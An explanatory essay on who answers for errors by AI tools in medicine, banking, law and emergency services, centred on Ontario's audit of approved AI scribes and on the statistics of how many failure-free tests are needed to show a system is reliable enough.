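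The Chamber also opposes any presumption that software for patients is riskier. It argues that a tool preparing a patient for a future appointment differs greatly from one telling the patient to change a dose today. That is true, but both patients may lack the knowledge to spot a false statement, so the FDA's concern still applies to the first tool, though the stakes are lower.

The third disagreement is over the word "competency", which the Chamber thinks suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. A doctor who passes a licensing exam can usually do many related things that the exam didn't test. Nobody can safely assume this of a language model, which may answer hard exam questions and then leave a drug off a list. But testing defined tasks also has a weakness, because people will ask an open-ended tool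 to do things that nobody tested.

Until the FDA decides what evidence it wants, some companies may hold back. MedTech Dive quotes the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman: "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." Elad Walach, who runs the medical AI company Aidoc, told the same outlet that specific guidance would be helpful but wasn't critical.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also classifies software by its purpose. Since 2023 it has held that a language model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be a medical device, while a general-purpose model with no medical claims probably isn't. NHS England's 2025 guidance on tools that record and write up consultations adds that software is likely to count as a device if it uses generative AI to summarise consultations. The hospital's tool might therefore be a device in Britain but not in the United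 States. Even if it is a device, an outside body might never examine it, because British law lets makers of devices in the lowest risk class declare their own compliance. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### Banks and the models they rely on

Banks had rules for checking models long before language models existed. A "model" here usually means a formula that turns data into a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. US regulators issued their main guidance on the risks of such models in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

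A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management practices to work out suitable controls for these models. The guidance therefore applies to a conventional formula that scores loan applicants, but not to a language model that summarises their applications for a loan officer. A summary that leaves out half of an applicant's income could lead to the same wrongful refusal as an error in the formula.

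For the models it does cover, the guidance says that experts should challenge the design, and that they should be independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. The bank should generally validate a model before first use and then compare its predictions with what happened. The same expectations apply to models from outside vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

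Much of this would transfer to language models, but not easily the comparison with real outcomes. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but if a model summarizes a loan application, a person has to read the application to judge whether the summary is fair and complete, because no later event will show it.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, even if the bank is within its scope, but they can still act against unlawful, unsafe or unsound practices. Other laws also apply whatever the technology. For example, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal.

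The agencies knew they had left a gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Supervisors had meanwhile begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

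A separate framework from the OCC (2026) helps examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. It covers testing, human control, vendors and "model risk management extensions", which suggests that the OCC wants to apply existing model risk management practices to newer systems. Examiners' questions may lead banks to collect evidence, but they don't set a maximum acceptable error rate.

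Britain has taken the opposite approach to scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its model risk principles since May 2024. In an April 2026 letter to ministers, Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank, describe the principles as "technology-agnostic" and say the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. So a bank can't ignore the principles just because a model is generative. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes them as a supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite".

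Broad principles leave banks to decide what validation means for a system that writes text. In October 2025, the PRA (2025) discussed with 21 firms how to apply the principles to AI. Breeden and Woods report that most participants at separate meetings saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Firms benefit from flexibility, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the principles are precise enough. The Bank of England is keeping its approach under review.

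### Lawyers answer for what they file

Legal regulators have mostly held lawyers responsible rather than regulating the tools. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing duties of competence, confidentiality, honesty to courts, supervision and fair billing to generative AI. The opinion is advisory and states set the binding rules, but most states base theirs on the association's model rules.

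Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and can't do, though they need not become AI experts. They must also get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that may learn from it. How closely they need to check the output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer must verify the authorities cited in a court filing, but one using a tool to summarize many contracts may not have to read them all if an earlier check on a subset showed that the tool's summaries were accurate.

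This allowance makes the opinion one of the few documents in any field that links the amount of human checking to test results, but the opinion doesn't specify how large the subset should be. If a lawyer checks 100 contract summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be around 3%, or 30 bad summaries in a set of 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a missed clause would cost the client.

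Courts also hold people responsible for checking AI output. Since January 2025 the Illinois Supreme Court has allowed lawyers to use AI without disclosing it in their filings, but they must review the output thoroughly and remain accountable for it. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk penalties up to prosecution for contempt of court. Under a California rule from the same year, courts that permit generative AI must adopt policies requiring their own staff to take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors.

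A proposed US federal rule of evidence, open for public comment until February 2026, would also set requirements for the tool itself. When a party offered a machine's output as evidence without an expert witness, the judge could admit it only if it met the reliability standard for expert testimony, which includes sound methods and sufficient data. The party would therefore have to show that the system works, whereas a lawyer who checks a brief has to show only that the brief is correct.

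### An emergency line with no rule for its translator

In some emergency services, nobody has assigned these duties. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a 911 centre in an Ohio city of 900,000 people that began offering machine translation for emergency text messages in 55 languages. Downing, a social worker who leads a team helping immigrant and refugee victims of crime, wanted to know what to tell them about the service. In September 2025 she visited the centre with Court and two colleagues to try it.

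The centre's staff had no evaluation data from their software supplier. The supplier used a Microsoft translation service that gave no access to the underlying model or its training data, and the researchers never established exactly what kind of model it was. The state of Ohio had a detailed AI policy for its agencies, but the city had no equivalent for its departments. Nobody measured whether the tool met its stated goal of faster responses, and no human translator checked its output, even afterwards.

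Both colleagues had trouble using the system in their own languages. It was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most of the area's Nepali speakers come from a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. One of the testers didn't know how to use a Devanagari keyboard. People who text the centre also never see the translation or learn that a machine produced it, so they cannot correct it.

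Court and colleagues had two testers at one centre, so they could not estimate how often translations fail. But the problem they found with Nepali affects nearly everyone who writes the language as local people do, so finding it did not take a large sample. A supplier could have discovered it in an afternoon by asking a few residents to send a text.

US civil rights and disability law requires emergency services to give meaningful access to people with limited English, and the centre provides human interpreters for voice calls. But the law doesn't specify what evidence a city should demand from a software supplier, and the staff had no specialist to ask.

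### Who answers, and who can check

| Field | Who answers for a wrong output | Evidence wanted before use |
|---|---|---|
| US medicine, software that is a device | Mainly the maker | Often a showing of safety and effectiveness; the FDA is still discussing what this means for generative AI |
| US medicine, excluded decision support | In practice, the clinician and the hospital | None for the FDA to review, but the clinician must be able to examine the basis for a recommendation |
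| US banking | The bank | Validation for conventional models; no specific guidance on validating generative AI in the April 2026 document |
| UK banking | The bank | Validation under principles that apply to any technology |
| Law | The lawyer | A reasonable understanding of the tool, then checks on the output |
| The Ohio 911 centre | Unclear | None from the supplier |

Holding the professional responsible works best if that person can check the output quickly and conclusively. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. A doctor can compare a dose with the order almost as quickly, but will find it harder to notice a missing warning. A dispatcher who doesn't read Nepali can't check a translation, however careful they are.

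Individual professionals also see too few cases to judge a tool. If a tool just met the hospital's limit, a doctor who reviews 1,000 drafts a year would see one harmful error every ten years, on average. If the tool were five times worse, the doctor would see one every two years and still have little reason to suspect a problem. Only the hospital or the provider can pool enough drafts to tell the two apart.

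## How does a written requirement become a check?

A hospital that pools thousands of drafts to measure its tool's error rate must first decide what counts as an error, because "the notes must be accurate" doesn't define one. People have to take five steps to get from a principle to a decision about a product. They state the principle, for example that AI should be reliable, and write a requirement for a particular kind of system. They then choose a measurable criterion, which sets what to count and how much is too much. Finally, they gather evidence and reach a verdict.

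For the hospital, the criterion is one harmful error in 10,000 drafts, and the verdict is whether to use the tool. Different people often carry out each step, and those who receive the verdict may never learn what was lost in the earlier steps. Ontario's government went through all five steps when it chose note-taking software for doctors, and an auditor later examined the paperwork.

### Twenty approved scribes

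An AI scribe records a consultation and writes the medical note. In April 2025 Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, introduced a list of approved scribe vendors for doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists, who could still buy from other vendors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (12 May 2026) describes how 20 vendors got onto the list.

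The province's AI Directive requires ministries to show that the AI systems they use are "reliable and valid". Few people would object to this principle, partly because it doesn't mention notes or drugs, or specify how often a system may be wrong.

Supply Ontario wrote the requirements in consultation with the health ministry and two health bodies, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. Vendors first had to declare that their scribes met certain conditions, such as producing comprehensive notes and having security controls. These conditions did not specify whose consultations the notes had to be accurate for. The auditor pointed out that a scribe may misinterpret a patient or doctor because of their accent. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled such bias, but did not ask for test results.

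Vendors who made the declarations went on to a second stage, in which evaluators gave them points. These points were the measurable criterion.

| What earned points | Maximum | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls (including 10 points for bias controls) | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract unchanged | 53 | 47 |
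| Clinical format, such as note templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 of 530 points (70%) for approval, and no single criterion had a minimum. Accuracy was worth 20 points, just under 4% of the total. A vendor with no accuracy points could still score 510, which is 139 more than it needed. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, and would have passed with the remaining 393. Even a vendor with no points for accuracy (worth 20), security (93) or bias controls (10) could score 407 and pass.

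Presence in Ontario was worth almost eight times as many points as accuracy. A vendor with no points for presence could score at most 530 − 159 = 371, exactly the pass mark, so it would have needed full marks for everything else. A vendor's location does not make its notes more accurate, though a province may reasonably want to support local companies.

The 4% figure slightly understates how much accuracy counted, because some of the points for clinical format depended on whether the vendor monitored and improved its notes. But a vendor could earn those points by following a procedure, even if its scribe recorded the wrong drug.

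### What two recordings could show

As evidence of accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their scribes and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed. Of the 20 vendors that won approval:

- 9 had scribes that invented information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned;
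- 12 had scribes that recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed;
- 17 had scribes that missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 of these did so in both.

Every approved vendor's notes contained at least one kind of inaccuracy. Some invented details are especially dangerous because they look like findings. One note included "no masses found", although the recording contained nothing about masses. A doctor who read the note later might conclude that a colleague had already looked for a lump.

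Two recordings can expose a bad scribe, but they are far too few to show that one is good. A scribe that made a serious error in one note out of ten would still write both notes without one 81% of the time. The recordings were also simulated, so they could not show how a scribe would perform across the range of real patients.

The vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result, which would involve no editing. If a scribe got half its notes wrong, five attempts would yield at least one clean note 97% of the time. The auditor did not report that any vendor had done this. Such selection would have hidden errors, so it can't explain why the evaluators found so many.

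The evidence on security was weaker still. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no independent security audit or certificate, and five submitted no assessment of threats and privacy risks. The rules let vendors provide documents later if they gave a date, and all 20 declared that they had the necessary ones. The evaluators checked whether audit reports arrived on time and whether they listed any exceptions, but not whether they covered the risks of AI. They also took the vendors' word that patients' data stayed in Canada.

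The verdict that reached doctors was a place on the list. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, recall an assurance that approved products met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". That was true in the sense that the vendors had scored enough points, but it gave doctors little reason to suspect that 12 of the 20 scribes had got a drug wrong.

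Raza and Spithoff consider the reliance on vendors' own statements a more important finding than the hallucinations. They also cite a journalistic investigation that found one approved vendor had used testimonials from nonexistent doctors. The false testimonials are a good reason to check the vendor's other statements, though they don't prove that those were false.

### The recommendations and the replies

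The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario give accuracy, security, privacy and bias more weight in future purchases of AI and set minimum scores for them. The agency refused to give them more weight, replying that the combined weight of the mandatory conditions and the scored criteria was appropriate, but it did not explain why. The mandatory conditions had rested on vendors' declarations, which weakens the reply.

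The agency agreed to set minimum scores, which matter more than weights because a vendor that misses a minimum can't make up for it with high scores elsewhere. But the agency said the minimums were meant to emphasise security and privacy controls and did not mention accuracy, so a future vendor might still win approval with no points for the accuracy of its notes.

Some of the agency's other promises were firm. It had already written annual security audits into its contracts with scribe vendors, and it would require bias test results in future. It said it agreed that live demonstrations should be mandatory, but promised only to "consider" them. The auditor wanted software that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note, a feature the existing scribes were not required to have. The agency promised to find out whether this was feasible.

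Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, defended the scribes on other grounds. According to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, he stressed that doctors make the final decisions, that the errors occurred in testing rather than in real use, and that scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week. The first point depends on whether doctors catch the errors, which experiments would have to test. The second is true but does not help the government much, because these tests were its own evidence about accuracy when it approved the products. A buyer could decide that the time saved justifies some errors, but only after estimating how many there are.

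The products have probably changed since. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting at which the auditor general presented the findings, notes that they apply to scribes available up to the summer of 2025. The auditor's office will follow up after two and five years, when doctors may be using very different versions. A later national programme, which drew on Ontario's work, included outside advisers in testing and live demonstrations. About 90% of the clinicians in it rated their scribe as valuable, though clinicians can value a scribe that sometimes leaves things out.

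### Who is allowed to say that a product complies?

Supply Ontario mostly relied on self-declaration, where a company checks its own product and states that it complies. This is cheap, and the company knows the product best, but it profits from a favourable result. The alternative is assessment by an outside body, such as the "notified bodies" that national authorities in the European Union appoint under product safety laws. These bodies are more independent than the company, but not completely, because they are often private organisations working under contract to the companies they assess.

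In management-system certification, outside auditors check whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, whereas in product certification they examine the product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that certifiers must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for products. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which assesses certifiers. A certifier accredited only under the first standard, they write, does not have the competence to assess technical systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so a certifier may have issued a certificate under it without examining any of the AI system's output.

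The EU's AI Act assigns conformity assessment procedures by type of system. *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, gives the rules for uses listed in Annex III. The 2026 amendment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the rule for regulated products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including hiring, credit and education | The provider | Its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process |
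| Biometric systems, such as some facial recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or official common specifications; otherwise a notified body | The same things as above if the provider does it; the quality management system and technical documentation if a notified body does |
| Regulated products, such as many medical devices | Normally a notified body | Whatever the product law requires, plus the AI Act's requirements, the quality management system and the technical documentation |

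A language model that ranks job applicants needs no outside examination before an employer buys it. The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* requires the provider to verify its own quality management system and examine its own documentation. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to such uses, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

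The hospital's drafting tool would normally go to a notified body if it were a high-risk medical device. Jacobs and colleagues show that, before the 2026 amendment, some product laws let the assessor examine the product without examining the organisation behind it. They thought this inadequate for AI because a single inspection reveals little about a system whose behaviour is hard to predict or changes over time. They also feared that the amendment, as first proposed, would let some assessors audit the organisation without examining the system. The final text requires both kinds of examination.

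Products that need no outside assessment under their own law fall outside the high-risk class, which leaves a gap. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from outside assessment, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that the exemption could include custom-made diagnostic software whose mistakes might kill someone.

When a notified body assesses a system under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it keeps the approved quality management system under surveillance after issuing the certificate. Self-assessment includes no such outside surveillance. Under either procedure, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

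Jacobs and colleagues caution that passing an assessment often doesn't show that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement, and doesn't protect the provider from liability for a defective product. Even a correct certificate also reflects any weakness in the criterion. If the assessor accepted a threshold of one harmful error in 100 drafts, a certified tool could still produce 500 harmful drafts a year at the hospital.

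The auditor cited Britain as an example for Ontario, because NHS England tells hospitals and doctors to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. But Class I is the lowest risk class, where self-declaration is enough, so a British doctor may also be relying largely on the vendor's word. Registration does give the regulator a record of the product and somebody to pursue if the declaration is false, which is more than Ontario had. A participant in a meeting described by the C.D. Howe Institute said that scribes generally fall outside Canada's medical device rules.

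### Can principles guarantee anything?

Ontario's difficulties began with a principle that was easy to accept but hard to apply. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this problem would be widespread. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many had settled on principles that closely resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt objected that AI development lacks four things that make medicine's principles work.

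Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas a company's main duty is to its shareholders. Doctors can also learn what good practice is from medicine's long history. Medicine's ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and detailed codes, have been tested. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, while a software developer usually doesn't need one.

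Part of the argument would hold even if developers became a licensed profession. People who agree that AI should be "fair" may mean incompatible things by it, and the disagreement appears only when someone has to write a specific rule. Agreement on the principle therefore doesn't justify the rule, and each step in making the principle more specific needs its own justification. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found this pattern in published guidelines, which agreed on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but differed on what these meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice.

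Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a professional code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Without enforcement, principles could provide "false assurances" that a system was trustworthy.

Defenders of principles reply that people have to start somewhere. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for applying AI ethics, describes the shared principles as a common framework that makes it easier for people to design AI together. It also attributes part of the gap between principles and practice to a lack of standardisation, which suggests that standards could narrow it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges that principles are vague, but proposes that until formal standards exist, a company's internal auditors can use them as a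 "North Star" and check a system against them before release. Mittelstadt would not object to much of this, since he thinks principles can focus public debate and recommends independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems. The disagreement is over how much to expect from principles before anyone enforces them.

The Ontario case supports Mittelstadt's logical point. Everybody could agree that a scribe should be reliable, but this agreement gave no reason to make accuracy worth 20 points instead of 100. The case also gives the defenders some support, because a vague principle was useful once an independent auditor with access to the files applied it. The auditor used the AI Directive's principles to argue that Supply Ontario should ask for bias test results, and the agency agreed.

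However, more detail would not have been enough. The same audit covered a facial recognition service for verifying identity online, and here the directive was fairly specific in requiring developers to train and test such systems on representative data. The vendor had tested 214 people and itself called the group "too small". By November 2025 the responsible ministry had still not dealt with the problem. It had a usable requirement and evidence that the product fell short, but nobody had made it act.

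The scribes also complicate Mittelstadt's contrast with medicine. Medical professionals judged the notes and spotted the invented blood tests and wrong drugs, so medicine's professional standards worked at the evidence step. But those findings then counted for almost nothing in the scoring. A standard could prevent this by setting a minimum for accuracy, but EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not set one. Supply Ontario could have set its own. If it had required 15 of the 20 accuracy points, a vendor with the average score of 12 would have failed.

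## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

A minimum accuracy score protects patients only if vendors must earn it on enough cases. To show that a system meets the hospital's limit of one harmful error in 10,000 drafts, a vendor would need about 30,000 test drafts without a harmful error. Even that number depends on assumptions that rarely hold in full.

### Where the 30,000 comes from

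Suppose a tool makes a harmful error in a share p of its drafts, and each test case is an independent draw from the hospital's real work. One draft is clean with probability 1 − p, so n drafts in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were one in 10,000, the tool would get through 1,000 drafts without a harmful error 90% of the time, so a clean run of that length would prove little. It would get through 30,000 only 5% of the time. By convention, a clean run rules out a failure rate at 95% confidence if a tool with that rate had at most a 5% chance of producing the run:

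(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so the minimum n is about 3/p. When p is one in 10,000, the exact minimum is 29,956 drafts.

By the same formula, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n clean tests. If a hospital tested 300 drafts and found no harmful errors, its tool could still have a harmful error rate of 1%, or 500 harmful errors a year. Two clean conversations, the number in Ontario's test, rule out only failure rates above 78%.

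Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same bound to eight sets of safety tests for language models. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that answered all of them harmlessly could still have a harm rate of 0.57% on prompts of that kind.

"95% confidence" means that if 100 tools with error rates exactly at the limit were tested, about five would pass. It does not mean a 95% chance that the tool is safe. A hospital that kept testing bad tools would eventually approve one.

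### Good tools can fail too

A tool that meets the limit may still fail the test. If its true rate were one in 20,000, half the limit, it would get through 30,000 drafts without a harmful error only 22% of the time. Even at one in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, it would fail about one time in four. *Available Guardrails* (2026) also reports that, for AI systems in general, the chance of passing falls sharply as the true error rate approaches the target.

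The hospital could allow for bad luck by tolerating one error, but would then need about 47,400 drafts. A tool with a tenth of the maximum allowed error rate would pass this longer test 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter one. For a success rate of 99%, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives equivalent figures of 299 tests with no failures or 473 with one.

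The hospital has to choose its rule for passing the tool before testing starts. If it planned to require 30,000 drafts with no errors, but extended the test to 47,400 after finding one error, a tool with an error rate exactly at the limit would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Rejecting a bad tool requires testing far fewer drafts than showing that a tool is safe enough. If 2% of a tool's drafts contained a harmful error, checking 300 drafts would reveal at least one 99.8% of the time. It therefore makes sense to start with a few hundred drafts and continue only if none contain a harmful error.

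### Errors that graders miss

The calculation so far assumes that clinicians notice every harmful error. If they catch 80%, a tool at the limit will appear to make 0.8 harmful errors per 10,000 drafts, and the hospital will need 3/(0.8 × 0.0001) = 37,500 drafts with no detected harmful errors. If they catch half, it will need 60,000.

The hospital also has to find out what share of errors its graders catch. It could plant 50 known errors among the drafts. If the graders found 40, their true catch rate could still be as low as 68%, and the hospital would then need more drafts, about 44,000. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. And if graders never notice a certain kind of error, such as a missing warning, grading more drafts will not reveal it.

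Reading the drafts is also the main expense. At five minutes per draft, 30,000 drafts would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one clinician's working time. A second language model could grade them more cheaply, but it also makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to use such a judge without losing statistical validity. People label a small set of outputs, and researchers use those labels to estimate the judge's error rates, then tighten the pass mark to allow for both the errors and the uncertainty in the estimate. When the limit is as low as one error in 10,000 drafts, that uncertainty can easily be larger than the error rate the hospital wants to measure. A judge that wrongly flagged one good draft in 1,000 would raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 drafts, ten times the three real errors expected from a tool at the limit.

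### Ten drafts for one patient

Suppose the hospital has only 3,000 suitable records, so it has the tool write ten drafts for each, and all 30,000 are clean. Drafts for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, because a confusing record is confusing every time. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of drafts per record, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same record, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. Dividing the total number of drafts by the design effect gives the approximate equivalent number of independent drafts. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 30,000 drafts are equivalent to about 5,450 independent ones, and the tool could still make 27 harmful errors a year. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 3,000, and the tool could make 50.

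Repeated runs are still useful for finding intermittent errors. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers ran each prompt 20 times on a small Meta model, and a single run agreed with the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small Google model failed in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature 0. But a bound from repeated runs applies only to the prompts tested. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate rigorous bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, which do not cover the next patient's prompt. If clinicians have time to read only a certain number of drafts, the hospital should have them read drafts for new patients rather than repeated drafts for the same patient.

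Results for different patients can also be linked. A tool that mishandles a particular drug may do so for everyone who takes it, and a test in a month when nobody takes it will miss the problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how such links can mislead, using a model with two parameters, the failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. In the most extreme case, every result repeats the first one, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

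Nobody expects real tests to be that closely linked, but even a small suspicion of correlation matters. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and assumes the worst about whatever the evidence leaves open. At first, each clean test raises this assessor's confidence in the system. After enough clean tests, confidence peaks and then falls towards zero, because easy test cases or a faulty grader seem a better explanation for such a long run than a reliable system.

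### Other patients and other versions

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability depends on the "operational profile", meaning which tasks users bring to a system and how often. Suppose a tool makes a harmful error in one in 2,000 drafts for patients who take many drugs and one in 50,000 for everyone else. If 5% of the test patients take many drugs, the average error rate in testing works out to about two harmful errors a year, well within the limit. If 30% of the hospital's real patients do, the tool will make about eight a year.

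Many tests deliberately use difficult cases, which helps developers find faults but doesn't show how often those faults will cause failures in use. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers can use difficult cases to estimate reliability if they know how common those cases are in practice and weight the results accordingly.

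A test record with no failures should state what it covers. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports success in all 604 attempts at turning plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models, but it claims a failure rate below about 0.5% only for the mix of cases and language models in the test. *Lumos* (2025) makes this systematic by having the tester define a distribution of prompts, draw independent samples from it, and certify the system only for that distribution.

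A model update raises the same problem, because the old results describe a different system. If the provider updated the model every three months, the hospital would collect 12,500 drafts per version. Even if none contained a harmful error, each version could be making such errors at a rate of 12 a year. The hospital could run each new version on stored records overnight, but clinicians would have to read the new drafts.

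Old evidence can keep some value if there are good reasons to think the change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of self-driving cars that move to a new operating area. If we assume 90% confidence that the cars are no less safe there, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area replace about 120 in the new one. This ratio depends on the example's assumptions and would not apply to a hospital, but it shows how much value old evidence can lose even when the change looks favourable.

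### A million years of testing

Engineers met these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so engineers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

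The two NASA researchers also examined the main ways around the problem, including fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, and they failed independently, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers also could not test for independence at the required level, since that would take as long as testing the whole system.

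A hospital that uses a second language model to check the first faces the same problem. If the first model makes a harmful error in one draft in 100 and the second misses one error in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one harmful error in 10,000 drafts, which is exactly the hospital's limit. But the multiplication is valid only if the second model is no worse at checking the cases the first gets wrong. If both models misread the same records, the true rate could be close to one in 100.

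Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test for the one-in-a-billion target in 1.32 years. They added that checking the answers often takes much longer than producing them. The drafting tool resembles this exception because it writes a draft far faster than patients leave the hospital. Its tests are slow only because people have to read the drafts.

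### What earlier evidence is worth

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief and updates it as results arrive. If the assessor starts with almost no relevant knowledge and a program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the assessor can give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a million hours after the same test, the assessor must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

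Suppose the hospital is 80% sure that a tool meets its limit, perhaps because similar hospitals have used it without trouble. The odds are then 4 to 1, and 95% certainty requires 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 4.75. If tools that meet the limit almost never make harmful errors and the others are exactly at the limit, the hospital needs about 15,600 clean drafts, roughly half the usual number. But if the good tools make one harmful error in 20,000 drafts, a clean run does less to distinguish them from bad ones, and the hospital needs about 31,200, which is no fewer than usual.

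*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also finds that prior knowledge helps substantially if a self-driving car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before the car reaches the road. A supplier's reputation rarely justifies expectations that strong. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a development method that succeeded on all of its first ten products an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next, if that product resembles the others.

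Vague starting beliefs can make test results look stronger than they are. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many failure-free tests would justify 99% confidence that software would handle its next 46 tasks without failure. An assessor who treated every failure rate as equally likely needed 4,602 tests. A cautious assessor, who accepted only a few broad features of that belief and assumed the worst about the rest, needed between 39,000 and 47,000. Under some sets of cautious beliefs, no number of later successes would be enough after a single failure.

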